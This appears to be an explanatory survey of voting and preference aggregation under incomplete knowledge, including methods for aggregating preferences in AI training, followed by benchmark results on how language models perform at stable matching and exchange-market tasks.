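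A group can stop collecting preferences as soon as there is a necessary winner. *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* (Lang, 2020) describes a procedure that asks all voters for their first choice, then their second, and so on until one option is certain to win. In practice, this saves a lot of communication. Knowing the possible winners also helps before the vote ends. For example, people answering a poll about meeting dates need to keep free only the dates that can still win.

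Sometimes a group has to decide before any option is certain to win. One method picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most points by which it could trail the winner. As Lang notes, this option may not be a possible winner. Suppose eight voters prefer both a and c to b but have not compared a with c, three rank the options b, a, c, and three rank them b, c, a. Option b gets 12 Borda points. Options a and c split the other 30, so at least one of them gets 15 or more and b cannot win. But either a or c could get only 11 points while the other gets 19, a regret of 8, whereas b can trail the winner by at most 7, so the method picks b. Asking some of the eight voters to compare a with c would usually be better than choosing an option that cannot win.

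### When the calculation is hard

Even if each ballot has only two completions, 30 ballots have more than a billion combinations. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* (Xia and Conitzer, 2011) identifies the rules for which a computer can avoid checking them all. In the table, "easy" means that there is an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the election. "Hard" means that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

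| Voting rule | Can this option still win? | Is it certain to win? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (one vote for a favourite) | Easy | Easy |
| Veto (one vote against the worst option) | Easy | Easy |
| Borda | Hard | Easy |
| Maximin (best result in an option's worst majority contest) | Hard | Easy |
| Copeland | Hard | Hard |
| Ranked pairs | Hard | Hard |
| Instant runoff | Hard | Hard |

The results apply when there is no limit on the number of options and all votes count equally. When votes count equally and the number of options is small and fixed, as when three friends choose between four cities, both questions are easy for every rule whose winner is easy to compute. Konczak and Lang also show that it is easy to tell whether an option can, or must, beat every other option in one-on-one majority votes.

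Under Borda, it is easier to check whether a candidate must win than whether it can win, because a single rival that can overtake it is enough to show that it need not win. To see whether a rival a can overtake candidate b, we complete each ballot in the way that helps a most against b and add up the scores. To show that b can still win, we need a single set of completions in which it beats all its rivals at once, and placing one rival lower on a ballot may move another up. Xia and Conitzer prove that checking whether a candidate can win is hard even if no ballot has more than four undetermined pairs.

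Konczak and Lang had claimed that possible winners were easy to find under Borda and similar rules. Their test compares an option's highest possible score with each rival's lowest possible score, but these scores may require different completions. In a variant of one of their examples, voter 1 puts a first and d last and leaves b and c unranked. Voters 2 and 3 prefer c to b to a and leave d unranked. Option b can score up to 6, while the lowest possible scores of a, c and d are 3, 5 and 0, so b passes the test. But b can never win, because c gains at least one point on b from each of voters 2 and 3, and b can gain back only one from voter 1.

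How hard it is to find possible winners also depends on the pattern of the gaps. Xia and Conitzer report that when new options appear after everyone has fully ranked the original ones, possible winners become easy to find under Borda but remain hard to find under Copeland and maximin.

### Arrow's theorem when the group may leave gaps

A group that does not need a single winner can leave some options unranked. Arrow's theorem assumes that the group can compare every pair of options, and without that condition the unanimity rule satisfies the others. Under this rule, the group prefers x to y exactly when every member does, and it has no preference between them when neither is unanimously preferred. The resulting preference is transitive and nobody is a dictator, but any member can block any group preference.

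Dropping completeness never does away with such vetoes entirely if Arrow's other conditions stay. Call a coalition decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever all the coalition's members do. Suppose C and D are both decisive, and take this profile:

| Members | Ranking |
|---|---|
| In both C and D | x, y, z |
| Only in C | z, x, y |
| Only in D | y, z, x |
| In neither | z, y, x |

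All of C prefer x to y and all of D prefer y to z, so the group must prefer x to y, y to z and, by transitivity, x to z. But only members of both coalitions prefer x to z. If no one belonged to both, the group's preference would contradict a unanimous one, so the coalitions must overlap. By independence, the group must prefer x to z whenever everyone in the overlap does, however anyone ranks y. A standard extension of the argument shows that the same holds for every pair.

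The members common to any two decisive coalitions therefore form a decisive coalition themselves, and repeating this step leads to one smallest coalition, which social choice theorists call an oligarchy. Each of its members has a veto. If the group could prefer y to x against a member's wishes, the people on the other side would form a decisive coalition without that member, which is impossible because every decisive coalition contains the oligarchy. An oligarchy can range from one person, a dictator, to the whole group, which gives the unanimity rule.

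Allowing individuals to leave gaps does not avoid this, since a rule that accepts partial rankings must also accept complete ones. The group must also decide how to treat a pair that a member hasn't ranked. Suppose one friend says only that a beats b, another only that b beats c, and a third only that c beats a. No two of them disagree about any pair. If leaving a pair unranked counts as agreeing with whoever ranked it, the group prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, which is a cycle. If it counts as objecting, the group has no preferences at all.

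### Ranking only where enough people agree

Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025), in *Selective Preference Aggregation*, propose a compromise between unanimity and a complete ranking. Their method sorts options into tiers and makes no comparison within a tier. A developer chooses a dissent limit τ below one half, and the method may place x above y only if at most that share of users do not prefer x to y. It works as follows:

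1. For each ordered pair, count the users who do not prefer y to x. Placing y above x would overrule them.
2. If the count exceeds τ times the number of users, draw an arrow from x to y. The arrow rules out placing y above x.
3. Merge all options that lie on a loop of arrows into one tier.
4. Order the tiers in the direction of the arrows.

Suppose five users all prefer A and B to C and D, but split 4–1 for A over B and 3–2 for C over D. With τ = 0, A and B form the top tier and C and D form the bottom tier. At τ = 20%, the method also separates A from B, and at 40% it produces a complete ranking. Options in a Condorcet cycle always share a tier. A funder with money for three grants could look for the smallest τ that puts exactly three proposals in the top tier and, if no τ does, fund fewer or find more money.

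Nobody has a veto once τ is large enough to overrule one user. The method avoids the oligarchy result by giving up independence and sometimes unanimity. For example, if one user ranks three options c, a, b and another ranks them a, b, c, both prefer a to b. But they disagree about how c compares with a and b, which creates a loop and puts all three options in one tier. Kadekodi and colleagues describe the ranking at τ = 0 as showing every comparison on which all users agree, but in this example it omits the agreement that a is better than b. A tiered ranking cannot place a above b while leaving c unranked against both, so a more general partial order would preserve more of what people agree on.

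Kadekodi and colleagues applied the method to five sets of real rankings. The table gives the share of pairs the method left unranked when it required unanimity and when it used the highest limit below one half.

| What people ranked | Users | Options | Unranked at unanimity | Unranked at the highest limit | Tiers at the highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 100 | 7 | 100% | 28.6% | 4 |
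| *Survivor* | 6 | 39 | 94.9% | 42.5% | 5 |
| US law schools | 5 | 20 | 40.5% | 4.2% | 15 |
| Computer science rankings | 5 | 175 | 100% | 95.5% | 3 |
| Sushi | 5,000 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 10 |

Only the sushi data produced a complete ranking, and it needed a dissent limit of 48%. An ordinary ranking of the same data would not show this much disagreement. The computer science rankings yielded almost no comparisons, which avoids overstating agreement but is of little use to a student choosing a university.

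The selective rankings were also stable. When Kadekodi and colleagues removed 10% of the individual preferences about law schools, the selective rankings reversed no comparisons. Borda reversed 1.6% of its comparisons on average, and Kemeny's rule, which selects the ranking with the least total disagreement, reversed 29.5%. The test counts only reversals, which favours a method that can abstain from a comparison.

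In another experiment, Kadekodi and colleagues used the method to prepare training labels. They used a dataset in which 123 people judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were toxic. They combined the labels of five people, trained a small classifier on them and tested it against the judgements of the other 118. The average error, which weights toxic and benign conversations equally, was 39.9% with selective labels and 44.5% with Borda labels. With selective labels, the classifier's error was 40% or less for about 60% of the test users, compared with roughly 20% with Borda or majority labels. Five annotators are very few, and the comparison with majority labels is uneven because majority labels have only two levels, while selective labels can have many.

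For missing preferences, the method has a guarantee similar to that of a necessary winner. If it counts every missing comparison as supporting neither option, any comparison it makes will still hold once the missing answers arrive. But it is unsuitable for typical AI training data, because it ranks one answer above another only if more than half of all annotators have said they prefer that answer, and each annotator sees only a few pairs. Kadekodi and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases everything may fall into a single tier. Looking for possible winners doesn't help either, because when people rank only the options they know, almost every option can usually still win, as Lang notes.

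### What a few comparisons per person reveal

AI developers therefore treat annotators as a sample. They don't need everyone's view of a pair to estimate the share of people who prefer one answer to the other. But even perfect knowledge of these shares can leave basic facts about the population open:

| | Half the people rank | The other half rank | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A | A 50%, C 50% |
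| Population 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B | B 50%, C 50% |

In both populations, every pair splits 50/50, so if each person gives us only one comparison, we can't tell whether half the population ranks B first or nobody does, however many people we ask.

*Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) classifies facts about a population by how many options people must compare at once to reveal them. Pairwise shares, the proportions of people who prefer one option to another, have degree two. They aren't enough to determine how many people rank A first among three options, but asking each person two pairwise questions is, because ranking A first means preferring it to both B and C. Half of population 1 ranks A first, and nobody in population 2 does.

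Halpern and colleagues report similar results for larger problems. If people score answers by a weighted sum of features, two comparisons per annotator are enough, under mild conditions, to determine how the weights are distributed in the population. Under other assumptions, asking for the best of three answers gives nearly as much information. A developer with a fixed budget might learn more about disagreement by asking fewer people two related questions each.

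### Giving each group its share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* aims to give each answer a probability close to the share of people who rank it first. A developer who has only pairwise shares can still put an upper bound on that share. Everyone who ranks an answer first also prefers it to every other answer, so the share who rank it first cannot be larger than the answer's smallest pairwise share. The method divides this upper bound, u, by the sum of the bounds for all answers to get the answer's probability.

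In the earlier example, 51 people rank three answers A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. The bounds are 0.51 for A, 0.49 for B and 0 for C. They add up to 1, so the model gives A 51% of the time and B 49%, in proportion to how many people rank each first. Borda and a maximal lottery each select a single answer instead.

For the two 50/50 populations, all three bounds are one half and each answer gets a probability of one third. The answer that nobody ranks first gets as much as the others, and each real group gets two thirds of its share. No method that uses only pairwise shares can do better in general, because with M answers none can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in every population. That limit is two thirds for three answers and 2% for 100. The guarantee is better when few answers have serious support, and a developer can calculate it from the data.

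Proportionality also limits manipulation. By misreporting its preferences, a group with share w can raise its favourite's probability to at most (1 + w)/2. This limit is loose for small groups, but no group can make its answer certain unless it includes everyone. However, proportionality also means that the model sometimes gives answers that most people like less. A rule that always picks an answer preferred by majorities to every alternative gives no probability to other groups' favourites, so no rule can both do this and be proportional.

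A test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films measured this trade-off. The proportional method gave every film a chance of being picked that was at least 49% of its share of supporters, while idealised reward training and Nash learning each gave no chance to at least one film that had supporters. But people preferred the proportional method's picks to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with about 78% for reward training and 77% for Nash learning. The upper bounds on the films' shares averaged 0.19, nearly four times the average true share of 0.05, so the pairwise data left those shares quite uncertain.

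Results for language models are less clear. A small model trained with the method on invented preferences about colours gave every colour at least 9% of its share, whereas one trained with DPO gave at least one colour almost nothing. On a dataset of ordinary prompts with groups that differ in preferred expertise, the corresponding figures were 14% for the method and 13% for DPO. The method can handle gaps in what developers know, but it assumes that each person has a complete ranking without ties, so it cannot represent people who are unable to rank the answers.

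### How much welfare the missing information can cost

A developer may care less about proportions than about people's average satisfaction, which depends on how strongly they feel. Suppose each person gives each answer y their own value r(y) between 0 and 1, and picks y over z with probability σ(η(r(y) − r(z))). Here σ is the logistic function, and η measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more.

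Let η be 10. Sixty people value answer A at 0.3 and B at 0, while the other 40 value B at 1 and A at 0. We expect about 57% of picks to go to A, so reward training and Nash learning both choose it. But A's average value is 0.18 and B's is 0.40. We would see the same 57% if everyone valued A about 0.03 more than B, and then A would be the right choice. No method can distinguish the two cases from these shares alone.

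A method's distortion measures this loss in the worst case. It is the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value the method achieves, under the valuations that fit the data and make this ratio largest. In the example, choosing A gives a ratio of about 2.2.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, derive bounds for large η. If each annotator makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about η/2 in some case, and Nash learning achieves this bound. Reward training without a penalty for drifting from the original model has a worst-case distortion of at least about η, roughly twice that of Nash learning, and Halpern and colleagues give an upper bound that grows with η². The worst case gets worse as annotators become more reliable because it is harder to tell how strongly they prefer an answer. Less reliable annotators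 pick the better answer more often when they prefer it more, but a very reliable annotator picks it almost every time, whether it is slightly or vastly better.

Including the penalty widens the difference between Nash learning and reward training. Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy that stays at least as close to the original model. Reward training's distortion can be exponentially worse than that guarantee, and it has no upper limit if developers do not draw the compared answers independently. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large this distortion is in the important case where the compared answers come from the original model.

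These bounds are a reason to prefer Nash learning when a developer knows little about the population and wants to protect average welfare. They do not show that it does better on typical data, and in the example above it picks the same inferior answer as reward training. A high average can also hide a group that gets nothing, and computing average welfare assumes that one person's 0.3 means the same as another's. Gölz and colleagues ask whether a method with a little extra information could beat the η/2 limit. The time annotators take to choose might provide some and be easy to collect. According to Halpern and colleagues, it can carry information about how strongly annotators prefer an answer.

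## How well models match and coordinate parties from complete rankings

The views discussed so far disagree about which ranking or voting rule an AI system should use, but they all assume that the system can apply the rule correctly. Hosseini and colleagues think a system should have to demonstrate this first. Under any rule, an agent acting for a user has to infer, compare and combine preferences. If it misreads the user's ranking, it doesn't represent her. It also can't find an arrangement that everyone in a group will keep to if it misreads their rankings.

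In *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025) give practical reasons to test how well language models handle rankings. They cite the growing use of these models in recruitment and ride-hailing, and proposals to train models on the combined rankings of many people. Mistakes with rankings would undermine all of these uses.

Complete rankings without ties are the simplest case. Wrong answers cannot be blamed on missing preferences, and a short program can check every result. An agent could also use such a program to do the whole calculation, but it would still have to recognise the type of problem and enter the rankings correctly. The tests described here measure how models perform without a program.

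### Stable matching and deferred acceptance

In a two-sided matching market, each party on one side ranks the parties on the other, and the task is to pair them up. The example here has three workers and three employers, each with one job:

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Worker 2 | X | Z | Y |
| Worker 3 | Y | X | Z |
| Employer X | 2 | 1 | 3 |
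| Employer Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Employer Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A blocking pair is a worker and an employer who both prefer each other to their assigned partners. The two have a reason to ignore the assignment and match with each other, which would leave their assigned partners unmatched. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair.

In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure that always finds a stable matching, called deferred acceptance. Each worker without a job applies to the highest employer on their list that has not yet turned them down. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, even if that means dropping someone it had kept earlier. The procedure ends when everyone has a partner. In the example, it goes as follows:

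1. Workers 1 and 2 apply to X, and worker 3 applies to Y. X keeps worker 2 and rejects worker 1. Y keeps worker 3 for now.
2. Worker 1 applies to Y, which prefers worker 1 and drops worker 3.
3. Worker 3 applies to X, which prefers to keep worker 2, and then to Z, which has nobody and accepts.

The result is 1–Y, 2–X and 3–Z. Worker 1 would rather have X, but X is matched with its first choice. Worker 3 would rather have X or Y, but both prefer the workers they have.

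The same reasoning works in any market. If a worker prefers another employer to the one they end up with, they must have applied there earlier and been rejected for someone that employer preferred. Employers replace a worker only with one they prefer, so this employer must also prefer its final worker to the one it rejected. The rejected worker and this employer therefore cannot form a blocking pair. The procedure must end because no worker applies to the same employer twice.

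A market can have several stable matchings. For example, worker 1 may prefer employer X and worker 2 employer Y, while X prefers worker 2 and Y prefers worker 1. Under deferred acceptance, both workers get their first choice if the workers propose, and both employers get theirs if the employers propose. The procedure gives everyone on the proposing side the best partner they could have in any stable matching, so choosing who proposes is a value judgement, much like choosing a voting rule. Members of the proposing side also cannot gain by misstating their preferences. This guarantee comes from the procedure, so a model that usually finds a stable matching in another way may not provide it.

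A small reading error can make the matching unstable. Suppose a model reads Y's list as 3, 1, 2 instead of 1, 3, 2. In the second step, Y keeps worker 3 and rejects worker 1, who ends up with Z. The model returns 1–Z, 2–X and 3–Y. Worker 1 and employer Y would break this matching, because worker 1 prefers Y to Z and Y actually prefers worker 1 to worker 3. The error changes the partners of four of the six parties. Misreading Z's list instead would have changed nothing, because only worker 3 applies to Z when Y's list is read correctly.

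### Exchange markets

In an exchange market, each person starts with one item and may trade it. An allocation is in the core if no group could trade their original items among themselves so that every member gets something they prefer to what the allocation gives them.

The standard method is top trading cycles. Everyone points to the owner of their favourite item, and whenever the pointing forms a loop, the people in it trade and leave. The others repeat the process with the remaining items.

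Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan hold bookings for a holiday cottage in June, July, August and September respectively. Ann wants July and Ben wants June, so they swap and leave the exchange. Cara's first choice was also June and Dan's was July, but with those months taken, Cara's next choice is September and Dan's is August, so they swap too. Cara would still prefer June, but Ann and Ben have their first choices and no reason to trade with her.

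When nobody's ranking contains ties, the core contains exactly one allocation, and this method finds it. With ties, a market may have no allocation that meets a stricter version of the core, and similarly may have no outcome that meets stricter forms of stability.

### Seven models on 2,850 questions

Hosseini and colleagues generated 300 markets, with 10, 20 or 50 parties on each side, and used them to test seven language models released between late 2024 and March 2025. In half of the markets, every ranking was random and independent of the others. In the other half, everyone on one side ranked the other side in the same order, as might happen if all employers ranked applicants by the same exam.

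The 2,850 questions covered four tasks:

- **Answering preference questions (900).** Some asked who was fourth on a party's list, some asked which of two partners a party preferred, and others asked whether a party with a given partner would accept a new proposal.
- **Detecting instability (1,050).** The model had to judge whether a given matching was stable.
- **Repairing a matching (600).** The model received an unstable matching and had to make it stable.
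- **Producing a matching (300).** The model had to find a stable matching from the rankings alone.

| Model | Preference questions | Detection | Repair | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.7% | 56.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.9% | 58.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 88.7% | 77.1% | 22.5% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 96.9% | 75.1% | 28.0% | 35.7% |
| o3-mini | 98.8% | 86.7% | 57.5% | 58.0% |
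| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2% | 88.2% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.7% | 92.4% | 61.3% | 68.3% |

The first two models were not specifically trained to reason step by step, and the other five were. The two groups' results differ widely on every task. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 99.67% of the preference questions correctly but produced a stable matching in only 68.33% of markets.

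That average combines near-perfect results in small markets with poor ones in large markets. The next table shows how often each of the five reasoning models produced a stable matching, with 50 markets behind each figure. (Gemini 2.5 Pro's six figures average 70.3%, slightly above the published overall rate.)

| Model | 10 a side, random | 10 a side, shared | 20 a side, random | 20 a side, shared | 50 a side, random | 50 a side, shared |
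|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-70B | 70% | 72% | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 76% | 90% | 14% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 96% | 68% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 98% | 42% | 86% | 0% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 98% | 90% | 88% | 8% | 40% |

In the largest random markets, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in four of 50 (8%), and no other model succeeded in any.

Markets with a shared ranking were usually easier for models to solve. Hosseini and colleagues connect this to the number of solutions, since a market with a shared ranking has one stable matching and a random market can have very many. But having more correct answers should not in itself make it harder to find one. A more likely reason is that a shared ranking allows a simpler procedure. The model can go down the shared list of workers and give each one their favourite remaining employer, and no employer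 ever has to drop a worker it has already accepted.

The failed matchings were often close to stable. On average, about 7% of the parties in Gemini 2.5 Pro's matchings belonged to a blocking pair, compared with 77% to 95% in random matchings, depending on market size. A company assigning staff to projects might tolerate a few people who would rather swap, but a public admissions system would have to explain to a student why a college that wanted her turned her away.

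The models knew of the right method but could not carry out a long procedure without mistakes. All of them mentioned deferred acceptance in their answers, although the standard prompt did not. Hosseini and colleagues also tried prompts that spelled out the algorithm, but these produced a statistically significant improvement for only one model, on small markets with shared rankings. Worked examples did not produce a statistically significant improvement either.

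### How small errors add up

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast between easy questions and hard matchings to compounding errors. A model that rarely misreads a preference list can still fail at a matching that requires it to read lists hundreds of times.

Deferred acceptance ends once every employer has received an application. In a random market with 50 employers, this takes about 225 applications on average if each one goes to a random employer. Each application requires looking up the next name on a list, and all but 50 also require comparing two workers, for a total of about 400 steps. Keeping track of who has a partner adds more steps.

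Suppose a model gets each step right with a probability of 99.67%, independently of the others. Its chance of completing 500 steps without an error is 0.9967⁵⁰⁰, or about 19%. At 99.5% per step, this chance falls to 8%, the rate Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved.

The same calculation underestimates performance in smaller markets. It predicts about 85% for 10 parties a side (roughly 50 steps) and 66% for 20 a side (roughly 125 steps), but Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 98% and 90% in random markets. This is partly because some errors are harmless, like misreading Z's list in the example, and a model can catch others by checking its work. But with 50 a side, the same model did worse than the calculation predicts, so its accuracy per step probably falls as the lists get longer. Compounding therefore explains only part of the drop.

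The 99.67% figure is also too rough for a precise forecast. It corresponds to three errors in 900 questions and combines markets of all sizes, although the stronger models made their errors mainly in the larger markets. Preference questions also don't test whether a model remembers which applications it has already processed.

### Detecting and repairing instability

Checking whether a matching is stable should be easier than finding a stable one, because it requires no sequence of proposals. It only requires looking for a blocking pair, a worker and an employer who prefer each other to their current partners. With 50 parties on each side, there are 2,450 pairs to check, and a single blocking pair makes the matching unstable.

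The models trained to reason were good at recognising random matchings as unstable, since these contain many blocking pairs and finding any one is enough. They were significantly less accurate when the matching had one blocking pair or none. These cases matter most in practice, because a reasonably good system will produce matchings with few blocking pairs.

The two basic models mostly answered "unstable". They were right about 80% of the time on unstable matchings and about 20% of the time on stable ones. Their overall scores were 57% and 58%. Always answering "unstable" would score 57%, since unstable matchings appear to make up 600 of the 1,050 questions. Hosseini and colleagues read the answers and found that these models often reported blocking pairs that did not exist.

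The repair results were the most surprising. For half of the repair questions, Hosseini and colleagues swapped the partners of two parties in a stable matching to create exactly one blocking pair, as in the mistaken matching 1–Z, 2–X, 3–Y. Reversing the swap fixes the matching. In markets with 50 parties on each side, Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired only 2% of these matchings when rankings were random and 16% when everyone on one side had the same ranking. It had produced stable matchings from scratch in 8% and 40% of the same markets, respectively.

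The models often returned matchings that were less stable than the nearly stable ones they were given. In the largest markets, 2% of the parties in the original matchings belonged to a blocking pair. In the matchings that the models returned, the average was 15% for DeepSeek-R1, 21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for o3-mini.

The prompt may be partly responsible. It asked for the stable matching that is best for the proposing side, which could lead a model to start over instead of looking for the one flaw. Repair can also be hard because satisfying one blocking pair can create another. A badly chosen sequence of repairs can cycle, although choosing the next pair at random eventually leads to a stable matching. Still, an assistant asked to fix one complaint about a work schedule should not create twenty new ones.

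### Training on worked solutions

Hosseini and colleagues also tested whether extra training helps. They generated 10,000 markets with 5 to 50 parties on each side, used a program to write out every step of deferred acceptance for each one, and trained three open models on the results. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged.

| Model | Stage | 10 a side | 20 a side | 50 a side | Preference questions, 50 a side |
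|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | Before | 3% | 0% | 0% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-8B | After | 55% | 44% | 0% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-14B | Before | 19% | 0% | 0% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-14B | After | 51% | 41% | 0% | 91.0% |
| QwQ-32B | Before | 83% | 24% | 0% | 91.7% |
| QwQ-32B | After | 100% | 100% | 0% | 99.0% |

The last column comes from separate training on preference questions. The other columns show how often each model produced a stable matching.

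Training greatly improves performance in small and medium markets. After training, QwQ-32B solved every market with 20 parties a side, which none of the larger models did without such training. This suggests that models can learn to execute the procedure reliably, at least up to a certain length.

None of the three models solved any market with 50 participants on each side. Compounding errors could explain this, because even at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 500 steps correctly is below 1%. The training set-up may also have contributed, because Hosseini and colleagues limited the models to 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) during training. The rankings in a market of this size contain 5,000 names and probably exceed that limit on their own, so the models may never have seen a complete solution for the largest markets. The result therefore does not rule out this kind of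 training for long procedures.

### Assigning students to colleges

Many real matching systems place several people with one institution. In *Reasoning with Preference Constraints*, Fauchard, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 369 such problems, each with 5 to 20 students and colleges with limited places. Some students rank only a few colleges. In this benchmark, leaving a college out means the student would rather have no place than go there, so a short list still contains all the preferences the matching procedure needs. This differs from a truncated list in which the missing options are unranked.

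Fauchard and colleagues tested four open models without special reasoning training (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B) and two with it (QwQ-32B and GPT-oss 120B). They judged each answer by several standards. A matching is feasible if no student has two places and no college exceeds its capacity. A feasible matching is stable if no student and college would both gain from being matched with each other. A stable matching is optimal if every student does at least as well as in any other stable matching.

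The two reasoning models did far better than the other four, and all six got worse as the number of students increased. Whether students ranked every college or only some made little difference. Including worked examples and pseudocode in the prompt tended to help the four basic models, but the two reasoning models got their worst results with these prompts.

Fauchard and colleagues also checked for blocking pairs without requiring feasibility. An answer can pass this check without any understanding of stability. If every student gets their first choice, nobody wants to move, so there are no blocking pairs, however overcrowded the colleges are. In the earlier example, sending workers 1 and 2 to X and worker 3 to Y would pass. Mistral 7B's answers fit this pattern. In the smaller problems, 56% had no blocking pairs, but only 22% were feasible and 6% were both feasible and stable. Its high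 score on this check is therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that it grasped stability better than the other basic models.

Fauchard and colleagues then gave five of the models up to five attempts at problems with 5 or 10 students. After each failure, the model learned which standards its answer had missed. The table compares a single attempt with the last answer in each series and with the answer that met the most standards:

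| Model | Standard | Single attempt | Last answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Feasible | 46.8% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | Feasible | 63.2% | 85.4% | 88.9% |
| Qwen 7B | Feasible | 23.4% | 43.9% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 7B | No blocking pairs | 26.3% | 7.6% | 19.9% |

Feedback often helped at first and then hurt. Llama 3 8B's rate of feasible answers peaked at 60%, but by the last attempt it was lower than with no feedback. Qwen 7B overfilled colleges less often after feedback but created many more blocking pairs. A system that makes repeated attempts should therefore keep its best answer, which requires a reliable way to check each answer.

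The stronger QwQ-32B improved on every standard it had not already met, and its share of optimal answers rose from 83% to about 95%. It is unclear how much the feedback contributed, because extra attempts help even without it. If each attempt had an independent 83% chance of success, five attempts would almost always be enough. Some problems are harder than others, so the real success rate would be lower, but Fauchard and colleagues did not test repeated attempts without feedback. They suggest that producing several different answers may matter more than learning from the feedback.

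### When the agent must discover the rankings

People who hire an agent to draw up a schedule may never write out their full preferences, and instead complain about what it proposes. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) simulates this by having a model assign workers to tasks without seeing any rankings. Each worker ranks the tasks, and each task has a ranking of workers that might reflect how well they suit it.

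The model has 100 rounds. In each, it proposes a complete assignment and learns of one to five blocking pairs, depending on the size of the market. It can write notes for itself that carry over to the next round. If it never finds a stable matching, its score depends on its final proposal:

score = 100 × (1 − blocking pairs in the final matching / average number in a random matching).

A stable matching scores 100 and a typical random one scores 0. If a model proposed 1–Z, 2–X, 3–Y in the earlier example, the feedback would be that worker 1 and employer Y form a blocking pair. The model could then infer that worker 1 prefers Y to Z and that Y prefers worker 1 to worker 3.

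Fish and colleagues tested eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025 on 12 markets of each size:

| Model | 10 workers | 20 workers | 50 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.4 | −4.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.6 | 25.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.5 | 29.9 | 16.1 |
| o4-mini | 93.3 | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 69.4 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 67.4 | 45.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100 | 100 | 86.1 |
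| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 90.5 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both released in the second half of 2025, found a stable matching in all 12 medium markets. Gemini 2.5 Pro found one in only 1 of the 12. On the largest markets, scores rose by about 50 points for each year later that a model was released.

No model fully solved any of the largest markets. GPT-5's score of 90.5 means that its final matchings contained nearly 60 blocking pairs on average. A random matching of 50 workers has around 610, because each of the 2,450 unmatched pairs has about a one in four chance of preferring each other to their assigned partners. GPT-5's result does not necessarily mean that it reasoned badly. Fish and colleagues cite proofs that an efficient algorithm can find a stable matching from this kind of feedback, but the proofs do not guarantee that 100 rounds are enough for 50 workers.

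The models' behaviour may partly explain why their scores differ. On the largest markets, lower-scoring models more often proposed a matching that contained a blocking pair they had already been told about. The stronger models also recorded longer chains of preferences in their notes, such as one worker's ranking of three tasks instead of two. GPT-4.1 wrote about preferences in as large a share of its notes as GPT-5, but its chains were shorter and it scored 10.9. With only eight models, these patterns are only suggestive, but they fit the task, which requires combining separate comparisons into a ranking and remembering it.

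### Results for later models

In the newest study of matching from complete, visible rankings, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They extended the tests to exchange markets and to simple allocation, in which people rank items that nobody owns yet. They also asked the models for outcomes with the best average or worst-case rank. All four models' performance still fell rapidly as markets grew, though they did better on goals with a well-known algorithm, such as stability and the core.

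When the prompt did not specify a goal, the models tended to run the standard algorithm for that type of market. This default is sensible, but it can hide a choice that the people affected might want to make themselves. For example, deferred acceptance favours workers when workers propose, and a stable matching may give some people a much worse partner than a matching designed to help whoever is worst off.

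None of these benchmarks includes a model released in 2026. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved every medium market in EconEvals within months of Gemini 2.5 Pro solving only one, so the market sizes at which the tested models failed are a poor guide to where newer models will fail.

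## Whether models notice that preferences settle nothing

An assistant that handles complete rankings well can still go wrong when the rankings contain no answer. It might book Vienna as if the holiday-maker had said she preferred it to Barcelona, or keep producing staff rotas when no rota can meet its users' condition. The August 2026 benchmark by Hosseini and colleagues, which also supplied the latest results on complete rankings, tests for both mistakes. It includes undetermined questions and infeasible instances (problems where no outcome meets the required solution concept).

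The same four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) received 3,360 prompts about preferences and 3,660 about matching and allocation. The tasks have four levels:

- Looking up one entry, such as Lisbon's position in a person's ranking.
- Comparing options for one person, either singly or in bundles.
- Counting across a group, such as how many people prefer Lisbon to Barcelona.
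- Constructing or choosing an outcome that meets a solution concept.

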